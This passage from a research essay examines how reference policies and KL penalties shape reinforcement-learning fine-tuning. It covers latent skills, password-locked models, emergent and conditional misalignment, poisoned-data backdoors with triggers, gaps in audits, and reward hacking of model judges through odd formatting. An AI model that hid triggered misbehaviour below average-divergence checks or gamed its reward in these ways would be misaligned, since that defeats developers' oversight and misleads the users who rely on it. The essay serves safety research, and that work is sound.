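An agent that is always in the mode therefore has a KL divergence from the reference of at most $\ln(1/w)$, however long the conversation lasts. With $w=1/1000$, this bound is 0.007 nats per token over 1,000 tokens and 0.0007 over 10,000, so the per-token average looks better the longer the bad behaviour goes on. Cohen and colleagues' Mixtral agent used its KL budget to switch into a mode of this kind, in which it stayed silent.

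A penalty has the same weakness when reward accumulates. Suppose each harmful action earns an extra $0.1\beta$. If the agent is anchored to the reference that chooses independently, its rate of harmful actions rises only from 0.10% to 0.11%. If it is anchored to the reference with the mode, the 100 gains add up to $10\beta$, and the best policy enters the mode in 96% of conversations. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ that selects whole conversations would enter the mode in at most 10% of them.

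Sometimes a prompt triggers a hidden mode in which the reference policy behaves badly. The agent then incurs no penalty for behaving badly too, because the reference does the same. If the agent can write the trigger itself, for example in its own notes, it is penalised only for writing the trigger.

### What training draws out of the reference

The danger of a hidden mode or skill depends partly on what reinforcement learning can do with it. Since 2025, researchers have debated whether this training teaches language models new abilities or mainly makes them use existing ones more often. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong.

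The usual measure of latent capability is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A high pass@k with a low pass@1 is therefore a sign of latent capability.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, an original 32-billion-parameter model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within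 256 attempts fell.

A model given many attempts may reach a correct answer by a lucky guess, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models could solve. On one set of school mathematics problems, the original model had at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. On a harder competition set, the original model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

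The developers of ProRL, a recipe for much longer training, replied that this pattern appears only in subjects where the original model was already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can expand reasoning substantially elsewhere. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested that claim on ProRL's own models, with as many as 16,384 attempts on some tasks. The original model and the later ProRL model both solved 2,388 of the 3,404 questions. The ProRL model also solved 48 that the original did not, but failed on 175 that the original solved.

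Some of this turnover is luck, since a model that can barely solve a question may or may not get it right in a given batch of samples. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses. The result slightly supports ProRL's developers, because 39 of the 48 gains were outside mathematics and an earlier ProRL model kept its lead on a few kinds of puzzle at every number of attempts tested. Mostly, though, training made existing skills reliable. On a hard graph-colouring task, the original model succeeded on 12% of single attempts and ProRL on 96%, yet both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts.

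Pretrained models can sometimes complete tasks that require tools, even though pretraining text contains few examples of tool use. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 pretrained models with their developers' finished versions on three tests of tool use. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the pretrained version of Gemma-4-31B completed 87.6% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, while the finished version completed 56.0%. However, the finished version completed 26.0% of tasks on every attempt, and the pretrained version completed none that consistently.

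In 36 of the 42 combinations of model and test, the pretrained model gained more from extra attempts, relative to its room for improvement, than the finished one did. The developers also used other kinds of training and haven't fully disclosed their methods, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The pretrained models were also given a simple prompt and a lenient reading of their tool commands, which the finished models ran without because they performed worse with them.

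### Why the agent stays near the reference, with or without a penalty

The KL penalty can't be the main reason for these results, because Yue and colleagues removed it when they compared training algorithms and the solvable set still shrank. When they added a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower. ProRL used a KL penalty but periodically reset the reference, so the penalty didn't hold the agent to the original model throughout.

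Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why training without a penalty can stay close to its starting point. A common algorithm called GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and adjusts the model according to each answer's advantage,

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon},$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every answer fails, every advantage is zero and the reward teaches nothing. With eight answers per problem and a success rate of one in a thousand, that happens more than 99% of the time. A KL penalty, if there is one, still acts on such problems, and it only pulls the agent back toward the reference.

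The loss of solutions has a different explanation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anchored Policy Optimization* that making a sampled correct answer more likely makes every other answer less likely, including correct ones that weren't sampled. Penalizing a wrong answer doesn't undo this, because most of the probability it loses goes to answers that are already likely. The unsampled correct answers then come up less and less often, so training has fewer chances to reward them.

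Wang and colleagues treat the reference's eight most likely tokens at each step as covering nearly everything worth keeping. For one 7-billion-parameter model, those eight included the next token of a correct written solution 97.5% of the time. But if misses were independent, they would include every token of a 200-token solution only about 0.6% of the time, although there are usually many other ways to write a correct one.

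The usual KL penalty does little to stop an agent from losing methods its reference can use. If the reference uses two methods equally often and the agent abandons one, the divergence is only $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, whereas the reversed divergence, which averages over the reference's actions, is infinite. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with the usual penalty, or with none, still solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before. Penalties based on the reversed divergence, or on a related symmetric one, improved both pass@1 and pass@k. In the exact KL-regularized solution, equally rewarded methods keep their original proportions, so the loss of methods must come from the way training approximates that solution.

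### Going beyond the reference

Other experiments did teach models to solve problems they had never solved in testing, by making the reward more informative. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, a 2025 paper on learning new algorithms, the starting model never passed all the checks on certain programming tasks, and training with a pass-or-fail reward didn't help. The researchers then gave partial credit for each check passed, and performance improved at first but soon levelled off. When they switched the partly trained model back to the pass-or-fail reward, it suddenly found the method, and its success rate rose by nearly 100 percentage points.

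Cai and colleagues used worked examples instead. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of the model's ability, gave it about 20 solutions written by a stronger model, and then continued with GRPO. Averaged over five starting models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. Two of their three test sets have only 30 problems each, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

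Training can also combine skills that the model already has. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) first taught a small Llama model the component skills and then used reinforcement learning to combine them, reaching 37% on its hardest test of new combinations. Training has more difficulty when a component skill is missing. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models that had practised basic skills transferred them only weakly to a task that also required an unpractised skill, splitting a set of points along a chosen dimension.

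*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) reports a 2025 theoretical result by Foster and colleagues that in many cases reinforcement learning can't succeed unless the starting model already has good coverage of the desired answers. Partial credit and worked examples can supply coverage that the starting model lacks.

### What each answer means for safety

If training mostly draws out what the reference can already do, developers can look for dangers before training starts. Any skill the agent will later show routinely should turn up if they sample the reference enough, but that may take a great many samples. A skill that appears once in 8,192 attempts would be missed in 1,000 samples 89% of the time, yet an agent could show it every time with a KL divergence from the reference of only 9 nats. Raising the success rate on graph colouring from 12% to 96% takes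 as little as 1.9 nats. Knowing that an agent does nothing its reference couldn't do therefore gives little assurance that it is safe.

If training can build new skills, even exhaustive tests of the reference aren't enough, and developers have to test the agent again after training. The experiments suggest that the reference is a fair guide to what the agent will be able to do when training uses a pass-or-fail reward and no outside examples, but a worse guide when it uses partial credit, a teacher's solutions or a long series of reference resets.

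All of these studies counted correct answers to difficult problems rather than harmful actions. Many reward hacks are easier than a competition problem, so a capable reference policy can probably already produce many of them.

### Skills behind a password

A model can also have a skill that even heavy sampling would miss. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately built such models by training a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. For programming, the capable model had 7 billion parameters and the weak one 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password.

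On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer carries so little information. Fine-tuning on one subject also recovered hidden performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

Reinforcement learning was less reliable. It recovered most of the programming skill, but on mathematics the locked model imitated such a weak model that it rarely gave a correct answer that training could reward. When the locked model produced random tokens, training recovered nothing. This fits the later findings on groups of answers that all fail.

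Most of these methods used no reference policy. The only ones that Greenblatt and colleagues describe as using one are variants of direct preference optimization, so the results don't show whether a KL penalty would have kept the skills locked. A single example is enough to unlock a skill, but that measures how little training the change needs, not how far the model moves. A strict KL budget could still keep a skill that appears once in a million times from becoming routine. When the password is in the prompt, however, the reference policy already shows the skill, so using it incurs no KL penalty.

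The researchers had hidden the skills behind a simple switch, and skills that are hidden naturally may be harder to unlock. In a toy test, models that had been locked throughout their training could still be unlocked, but they needed two to four times as many examples as models locked afterwards.

### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Training can bring out bad behaviour as well as skill. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with hidden security flaws that users hadn't asked for. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen coding models, and it did not appear when the training code was secure or when users had asked for insecure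 code for teaching.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version behaved well on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. For GPT-4o the figure was 0.3%.

Developers might expect good examples to dilute the effect of a few bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked both models eight open-ended questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python text.

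| Share of insecure code | Model | Misaligned, ordinary prompt | Misaligned, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The good conversations confined the misconduct to prompts that resembled the bad data. Some misconduct remained even when insecure code made up only 5% of the data.

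This was supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers list no KL penalty among its settings. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that a KL penalty toward the original model largely prevents emergent misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) reported emergent misalignment in reinforcement learning of the kind Anthropic uses for its own models. Dubiński and colleagues presume that this training used GRPO or a similar algorithm, which can run with or without a KL penalty, so the result doesn't settle whether emergent misalignment can arise despite an anchor.

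### Backdoors as a fault of the reference

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. An attacker can create one by planting poisoned examples in the training data, and a developer can do so by accident. In an earlier experiment that Dubiński and colleagues describe, Betley's team mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all paired with the same unusual formatting instruction. GPT-4.1 trained on this mixture behaved normally without the instruction, but when a prompt contained it, the model took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. The poisoned examples made up less than 3% of the total, and most were harmless on their own, such as an answer naming Wagner as a favourite composer.

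If a backdoored model becomes the reference, a KL penalty helps preserve the backdoor, because it penalises the agent for behaving well on prompts that contain the trigger. Suppose the reference behaves badly on 99% of those prompts. An agent that behaves badly on only 1% of them has a KL divergence of 4.5 nats from the reference on those prompts. The optimal policy diverges that far only if the reward for bad behaviour is at least $9.2\beta$ lower than the reward for good behaviour, where $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient.

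The bigger problem is usually that the designers don't know the trigger. If no training prompt contains it, the reward never scores the bad behaviour, so training doesn't directly discourage it. Measuring the agent's average divergence from the reference policy doesn't reveal it either. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, and the agent diverges by 10 nats on those prompts and not at all on others, the average is only 0.001 nats. An average that small can hide either a new backdoor or the removal of an old one.

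Later training on good examples weakens hidden behaviour but does not reliably remove it. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), as cited by Kaczér and colleagues, found that backdoors could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and training on adversarial prompts. Dubiński and colleagues saw a milder form of this persistence in GPT-4o models trained on insecure code. After further training on 10,000 examples of good conduct, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary prompts, but 0.41% of their answers were misaligned with the Python format, about ten times the ordinary rate. Few users would encounter a fault that rare, but a reward that favours misaligned answers could make them common again.

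Another remedy, inoculation prompting, can create its own trigger. Developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look requested, so that the model is less likely to adopt it generally. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on the Hitler data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without that instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler, even with the formatting trigger, whereas models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the instruction, the inoculated models claimed to be Hitler nearly every time. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

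### What audits find and miss

Tests with ordinary prompts are good at finding misconduct that appears everywhere, but they can completely miss misconduct that appears only under certain conditions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the fish recipes, 20% of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to eight standard questions asked 100 times each. Those 800 clean answers put the rate below 0.4% with 95% confidence, but only for questions of that kind. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

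They knew to ask about fishing because they had made the data. A developer with access to a reference's training data can look for odd clusters of examples and write prompts that resemble them. Greenblatt and colleagues note that many defences against backdoors work similarly, by searching the data for poisoned examples. But someone who downloads a model to use as a reference often has no training data to search.

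Fine-tuning on good examples is a stronger test for hidden skills than prompting, but its strength depends on the quality of the examples. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned on answers from a weaker model, they recovered only part of the ability that the password unlocked. An auditor checking whether a model exceeds human experts at something dangerous may not have good enough examples. And since some untried prompt might always reveal more, auditors can show that a reference has a skill much more easily than they can show that it doesn't.

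### The case that small shifts are safe

Most fine-tuning leaves a model's behaviour largely unchanged. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers, even with the classroom prompt that drew them from the version trained on insecure code. The model trained on poisonous fish recipes was as accurate as the original on a standard test of truthfulness. In Wu and colleagues' six main comparisons, the trained models still solved 93% to 99% of the questions that their reference models could.

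A sufficiently small KL divergence from the reference limits how often an agent can enter a mode that is rare in the reference. If the agent's total divergence over whole conversations is 0.02 nats, a mode that the reference enters once in 1,000 conversations can rise to at most about 1.2%. A budget of 20 nats, a thousand times larger, would allow the agent to enter that mode in every conversation.

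Keeping the training data close to what the model would write itself also seems to help. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt. When GPT-4.1 had written the wrong answers itself, it later gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time under the same prompt, and never under similar or opposite prompts. When another model had written them, the rate under the same prompt was 21.6%. In two other models, conditional misalignment increased as the training answers became less probable under the model, although switching to a model's own answers clearly helped only one of them. These results favour keeping an agent close to a sound reference. Staying close doesn't protect against a backdoor that the reference already has, because even an unchanged copy of the reference would have it.

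## Earlier fine-tuned checkpoints as the reference

A developer can choose a reference that has done well in tests, though no test can rule out hidden behaviour. For chatbots, this reference is usually an earlier checkpoint of the same model, saved after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning.

### Why developers choose the supervised checkpoint

Developers choose this reference partly for convenience. Reinforcement learning starts from a copy of the checkpoint, so the agent's divergence from it is zero at first. If developers train only a small add-on to the network, they can also get the reference's probabilities by switching the add-on off. Kaczér and colleagues note that this takes very little extra memory.

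A better reason to use the supervised checkpoint as the reference is that the reward model is usually trained on its answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) sets out the usual recipe, in which the checkpoint writes two answers to each prompt, people choose the better one, and the reward model is trained on their choices. As the agent moves away from the checkpoint, it writes answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, and the scores become less reliable. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee depends on how well the proxy tracks the true reward on the reference's own behaviour, so it is more likely to hold for this checkpoint than for another model whose answers nobody rated.

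Developers can test a checkpoint as thoroughly as a finished product, but researchers often test them only lightly. Kaczér and colleagues study a defence that depends on a safe reference, and they presume that the original model is aligned. Their measurements mostly support this. The original model gave misaligned answers to 0.08% of general questions and about 3% of held-out coding requests. An agent limited to a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from that model could still raise the 0.08% rate to about 73%.

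Supervised fine-tuning also leaves much of the pretrained model in place. In situations the example answers don't cover, the checkpoint can keep the leanings it learned from pretraining text, along with any hidden skills or backdoors. Imitating good answers also doesn't teach a model to rank them. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tested two supervised checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on pairs of answers scored by GPT-4 in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. The checkpoints gave the answer GPT-4 scored higher the greater probability only 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Length may explain some of this, because longer answers have lower total probability and GPT-4 tends to favour them.

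### When the worse answer stays on top

A reference that ranks answers wrongly can pass the error on. For a policy $\pi$, let

$$\delta_\pi=\ln\pi(y_w\mid x)-\ln\pi(y_l\mid x)$$

be its preference for the better answer $y_w$ over the worse answer $y_l$. As with any two answers, the KL-regularized solution adds the reward difference divided by $\beta$ to the reference's preference. If the reference favours the worse answer by more than that, so does the best policy, even when the reward is perfectly accurate. Suppose the reference makes the worse answer 20 times as likely as the better one, so $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is about −3, and the better answer earns 0.2 more reward. With $\beta=0.1$, training adds 2, and the worse answer is still 2.7 times as likely. With $\beta=0.05$, training adds 4, and the better answer comes out ahead by the same factor.

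Direct preference optimization (DPO) can hide the problem. Its loss on each pair is

$$-\ln\sigma\big(\beta(\delta_\pi-\delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

which depends only on how far the model has improved on its reference. In the example with $\beta=0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60, so training appears to be working while the model still prefers the worse answer.

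*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the push toward the better answer weakens as the model improves. Each pair's influence on training is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta(\delta_\pi-\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}))$, which starts at 0.5. If $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}=-20$ and $\beta=0.1$, this factor has dropped to 0.12 by the time the two answers are equally likely, so training may stall before the model ranks them correctly.

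Their conclusion that DPO and ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback pursue different objectives in such cases seems overstated. They acknowledge that the best policy under ordinary reinforcement learning also prefers the worse answer, and with accurate preference data, that same policy minimizes DPO's loss. With either method, the error comes from the reference and the choice of $\beta$. Their extra constraint, which pushes the model to rank the better answer first in absolute terms, does address the error.

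Replacing the reference with a stronger one helps only to a limited extent. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026), stronger references favoured the worse answer less often, but even a reference already trained on preferences with another method, SimPO, still did so on about 45% of pairs.

### How strong the penalty should be, and toward which model

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their two checkpoints with DPO at several values of $\beta$, using each checkpoint as its own reference. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to its own on 804 prompts, corrected for length. It also shows how often the model gave the higher probability to the better answer in a pair.

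| $\beta$ | Mistral: preferred | Mistral: ranks correctly | Tulu 2: preferred | Tulu 2: ranks correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference itself | 7.6% | 43.5% | 8.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 49.5% | 9.4% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 51.3% | 10.0% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 54.4% | 10.5% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 60.5% | 7.9% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | 70.4% | unusable text | 68.0% |

The developers of both models had used $\beta=0.1$, a stronger penalty than ideal, and neither model ranked answers correctly even half the time after training with it. Ranking kept improving as $\beta$ fell, but below a certain point the writing got worse, and Tulu 2 broke down entirely. With a small $\beta$, a few tokens gained or lost a great deal of probability, which Liu and colleagues think made the models unstable. The best values for these small 2023 models won't carry over to current ones, but the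 narrow range between too strong and too weak is a reason to tune $\beta$ for each new reference.

Removing the reference from the DPO formula didn't beat DPO with a well-chosen $\beta$. Liu and colleagues then used two stronger models as references. These improved results only when they resembled the model being trained, probably in architecture or pretraining text. A developer therefore can't count on the best-behaved model available to anchor an unrelated one, although these tests measured answer quality, not safety.

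*Pre-DPO* (2025) takes the matching further by using a reference that has already trained on preference data. The researchers split a preference dataset in half and found that the reference worked better when it had trained on the same half as the model it was guiding. They attribute this to the reference's better information about where training should go. This is a drawback for safety because, if the preference data contains a systematic error, the reference has already learned it and the penalty no longer discourages the model from learning it too.

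### Many small steps

*Pre-DPO* moves the reference once. Reference resets move it repeatedly, by making the current policy the new reference every so often. Suppose training reaches the best policy in each stage before the next reset, and the reward stays the same. Starting from the original reference $\pi_0$, the first stage gives $\pi_1\propto\pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}$. The next stage uses $\pi_1$ as its reference, so it gives $\pi_2\propto\pi_1\,e^{r/\beta}\propto\pi_0\,e^{2r/\beta}$. After $k$ stages,

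$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{k\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)=\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta/k}\right).$$

Training for $k$ stages at strength $\beta$, with each stage using the previous checkpoint as its reference, has the same solution as a single stage with strength $\beta/k$, as Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) show in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Ten stages at full strength therefore permit as much drift as one stage with a tenth of the penalty.

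The driver who parks on the ramp one time in a thousand shows how easily a developer could miss this. Suppose parking earns 5 more points than merging, with $\beta=5$.

| Stages completed | Parks on the ramp | Divergence from the latest reference (nats) | Divergence from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 13% | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 52% | 0.12 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 96% | 0.03 | 6.4 |

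A developer who measured only the divergence from the latest reference would never see more than 0.12 nats. The ten measurements sum to only 0.48 nats, which understates the total divergence because KL divergences over successive steps aren't additive.

Resets weaken hard limits too. A KL budget measured from the latest reference starts over after every reset. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ makes no action more than ten times as likely as its reference does, but if three are chained, each serving as the reference for the next, the last can make an action up to a thousand times as likely as the original reference does. Whatever reference the penalty uses, developers should keep measuring the divergence from the last checkpoint they tested thoroughly.

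### Why resets can still raise the true reward

Ackermann and colleagues found that resets can do something a smaller $\beta$ can't, although the formula implies otherwise. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one, trained on the large model's outputs, as the proxy. The table shows how often the large reward model scored the trained model's summary above a human-written one.

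| Model | Supervised checkpoint | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets gave a large gain in three of the four models. For Pythia 1B, the researchers compared a run with resets and $\beta=0.3$ to a run with a fixed reference and $\beta=0.06$. At the point where the formula makes the two equivalent, they had similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a much higher true reward. No fixed $\beta$ that the researchers tried matched the resets. They also tried keeping the original reference and lowering $\beta$ stage by stage, so that each stage had the same best policy as under resets, but this closed only part of the gap.

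The best policies are the same, so the difference must come from the route that training takes. Ackermann and colleagues attribute it to the shape of the reward around the policy. A flawed reward often has sharp peaks, where a small change to an answer, such as odd formatting, earns a far higher score. An answer's true quality seldom changes so abruptly, so a sharp peak is probably a mistake in the proxy reward. A policy in a flat region, where small changes to the network hardly affect the reward, is less likely to be exploiting such a mistake.

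Their measurements fit this account. After each reset, the reward rose quickly and so did the gradient, which determines how training changes the network. Once the reward levelled off, further training shrank the gradient and made the reward less sensitive to random changes to the network. The proxy's scores for the policy's current summaries also agreed better with the large reward model's. The next stage then started from a policy whose summaries the proxy scored more accurately, and the new reference helped keep the agent near that policy. Stages have to be long for this to work, since the gradient shrinks noticeably only after the reward has stopped rising.

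The supporting proof covers continuous actions with normally distributed noise, not text, and it doesn't rule out a proxy that is wrong over a wide, flat region. The benefit was also less clear on general instructions, where GPT-4.1-nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. Resetting the reference scored 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% on three model sizes, against 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for keeping it fixed. Resetting the reference in DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit, made little difference on the summaries.

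These experiments measured average quality, so they don't show whether resets make a rare harmful action more common. The formula suggests they could if the reward favours that action.

### Recovering from a bad start

Developers often collect new human judgments as the agent changes, retrain the reward model, and train the agent again. Wolf and colleagues studied this process, called iterated RLHF, over four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and trained much smaller reward models on its choices.

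They compared three starting policies for each round: the supervised checkpoint, the previous round's final policy, and a compromise that averaged the network weights of the previous round's starting and final policies. In each case, the starting policy was also the reference for the round.

Restarting each round from the supervised checkpoint was more reliable than continuing from the previous policy or averaging the weights. In the first round, agents moved more than 200 nats from the checkpoint and their true reward fell sharply, despite a penalty with a weight of only 0.0001. Agents that restarted from the checkpoint in later rounds avoided this collapse because the retrained reward models were harder to exploit. Agents that continued from the previous policy exploited the reward again in the second round, and their average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth.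 Agents that combined preference data in the same way but restarted from the checkpoint improved every round, so the starting point seems to have been the problem. Averaging the weights steadily improved results overall but didn't recover the worst runs.

Wolf and colleagues blame the failure to recover on a loss of variety. After long optimization, the policy produces such a narrow range of answers that training finds few better ones to reinforce. The reset formula points to another difficulty. If each round has its own reward model $r_i$ and reaches its best policy, continuing from the previous policy gives

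$$\pi_k\;\propto\;\pi_0\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1+r_2+\dots+r_k}{\beta}\right).$$

An early mistake therefore stays in the sum. Suppose $r_1$ overrates a worthless answer by $10\beta$ and $r_2$ scores it the same as its alternatives. After the second round, the odds of that answer are still about 22,000 times what they were under the original reference. Later reward models have to underrate the answer to undo the mistake, whereas an agent that returns to the checkpoint needs only a current reward model that scores it correctly. With a penalty as weak as 0.0001, real training probably stayed far from this solution, so the loss of variety more likely caused the failures in these runs.

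Restarting throws away what the agent learned in earlier rounds and ties every round to the same checkpoint. Continuing might be less risky with a better reward model. When Wolf and colleagues enlarged the reward models from 70 to 160 million parameters, the weight-averaging method improved considerably but still didn't outperform restarting. For most methods, the gains shrank after the third round.

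Continuing from the latest policy worked well for Ackermann and colleagues but badly for Wolf and colleagues. The two studies used different tasks, models and penalty strengths. Ackermann and colleagues tried penalty values between 0.2 and 0.5 for their resets, thousands of times the 0.0001 that Wolf and colleagues used. A reset preserves whatever the policy has become, so it makes sense only after tests show that the current policy is still good. Both groups could consult a simulated judge, but a developer would have to collect new human judgments or run new safety tests before each reset.

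### Recipes with resets and recipes without a penalty

ProRL, the recipe for prolonged training, resets the reference for a different purpose, to keep training going. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the KL penalty eventually outweighs the reward, so ProRL's developers reset the reference when the reward stops improving. But this also removes the restraint just when the agent has moved far enough from the old reference for the restraint to matter.

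Other developers drop the penalty altogether. Ackermann and colleagues write that this is generally true of recent training with automatic checkers, citing the reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as examples. The developers of Kimi K2 kept the penalty to stabilize training. All three reports date from 2025, so they are weak evidence about how developers trained the leading models of 2026.

The case for dropping the penalty is stronger when the reward is hard to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues trained small Qwen 2.5 models on school arithmetic problems with two kinds of reward. One was a fixed rule that compared the model's answer with the correct one. The other was a score from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that was given the correct answer. Both also included points for formatting. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

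| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Fixed rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the fixed rule, the KL penalty didn't improve results and lowered the smaller model's score by eight points. With the judge, the larger model trained without a penalty did worse than it had before training. Models trained without a penalty learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The researchers didn't tune the penalty's strength for these problems, so a better-chosen strength might have helped more.

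The last column shows their alternative, gradient regularization, which discourages sharp peaks directly. The agent maximizes its average reward minus a multiple of the squared size of the gradient, with no reference policy to stay near. It beat the KL penalty in every one of these tests and on the general instructions. But it protects only against errors that show up as sharp peaks. If a reward consistently favours a harmful action by a wide margin, a flat region may be harmful too, and the agent has no well-behaved policy to hold it back. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their theory covers only certain kinds of reward hacking and that developers should monitor for others.

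### An aligned checkpoint as a defence

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models face a different danger. A customer's data, whether malicious or just careless, can cause emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave in general. Kaczér and colleagues tested whether a penalty toward the original model prevents this. They trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on subtly harmful answers in four fields and minimized

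$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}+0.1\,\mathrm{KL},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual loss for imitating the training answers and the KL term measures the divergence from the original model on the same data. The table shows the share of misaligned answers, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, on general questions and on held-out questions from the same field.

| Training data | General, no penalty | General, with penalty | Same field, no penalty | Same field, with penalty |
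|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty removed about nine-tenths of the general misconduct. Staying close to the original model was worthwhile because that model had almost none, but the remaining rate of 2% was still about 25 times the original model's. The penalty also kept the writing coherent. At most 2.3% of answers to general questions were incoherent with the penalty, compared with 11% to 23% without it. Most of these figures come from a single training run.

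The penalty interferes with learning in general, including learning the customer legitimately wants. To measure this, the researchers invented an algebra task in which the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division swap meanings. Without a penalty, the model solved 30% to 38% of the problems in the three versions with swapped symbols. With the penalty, it solved at most 1%, the same as before training. When the symbols kept their ordinary meanings, the penalty did no harm.

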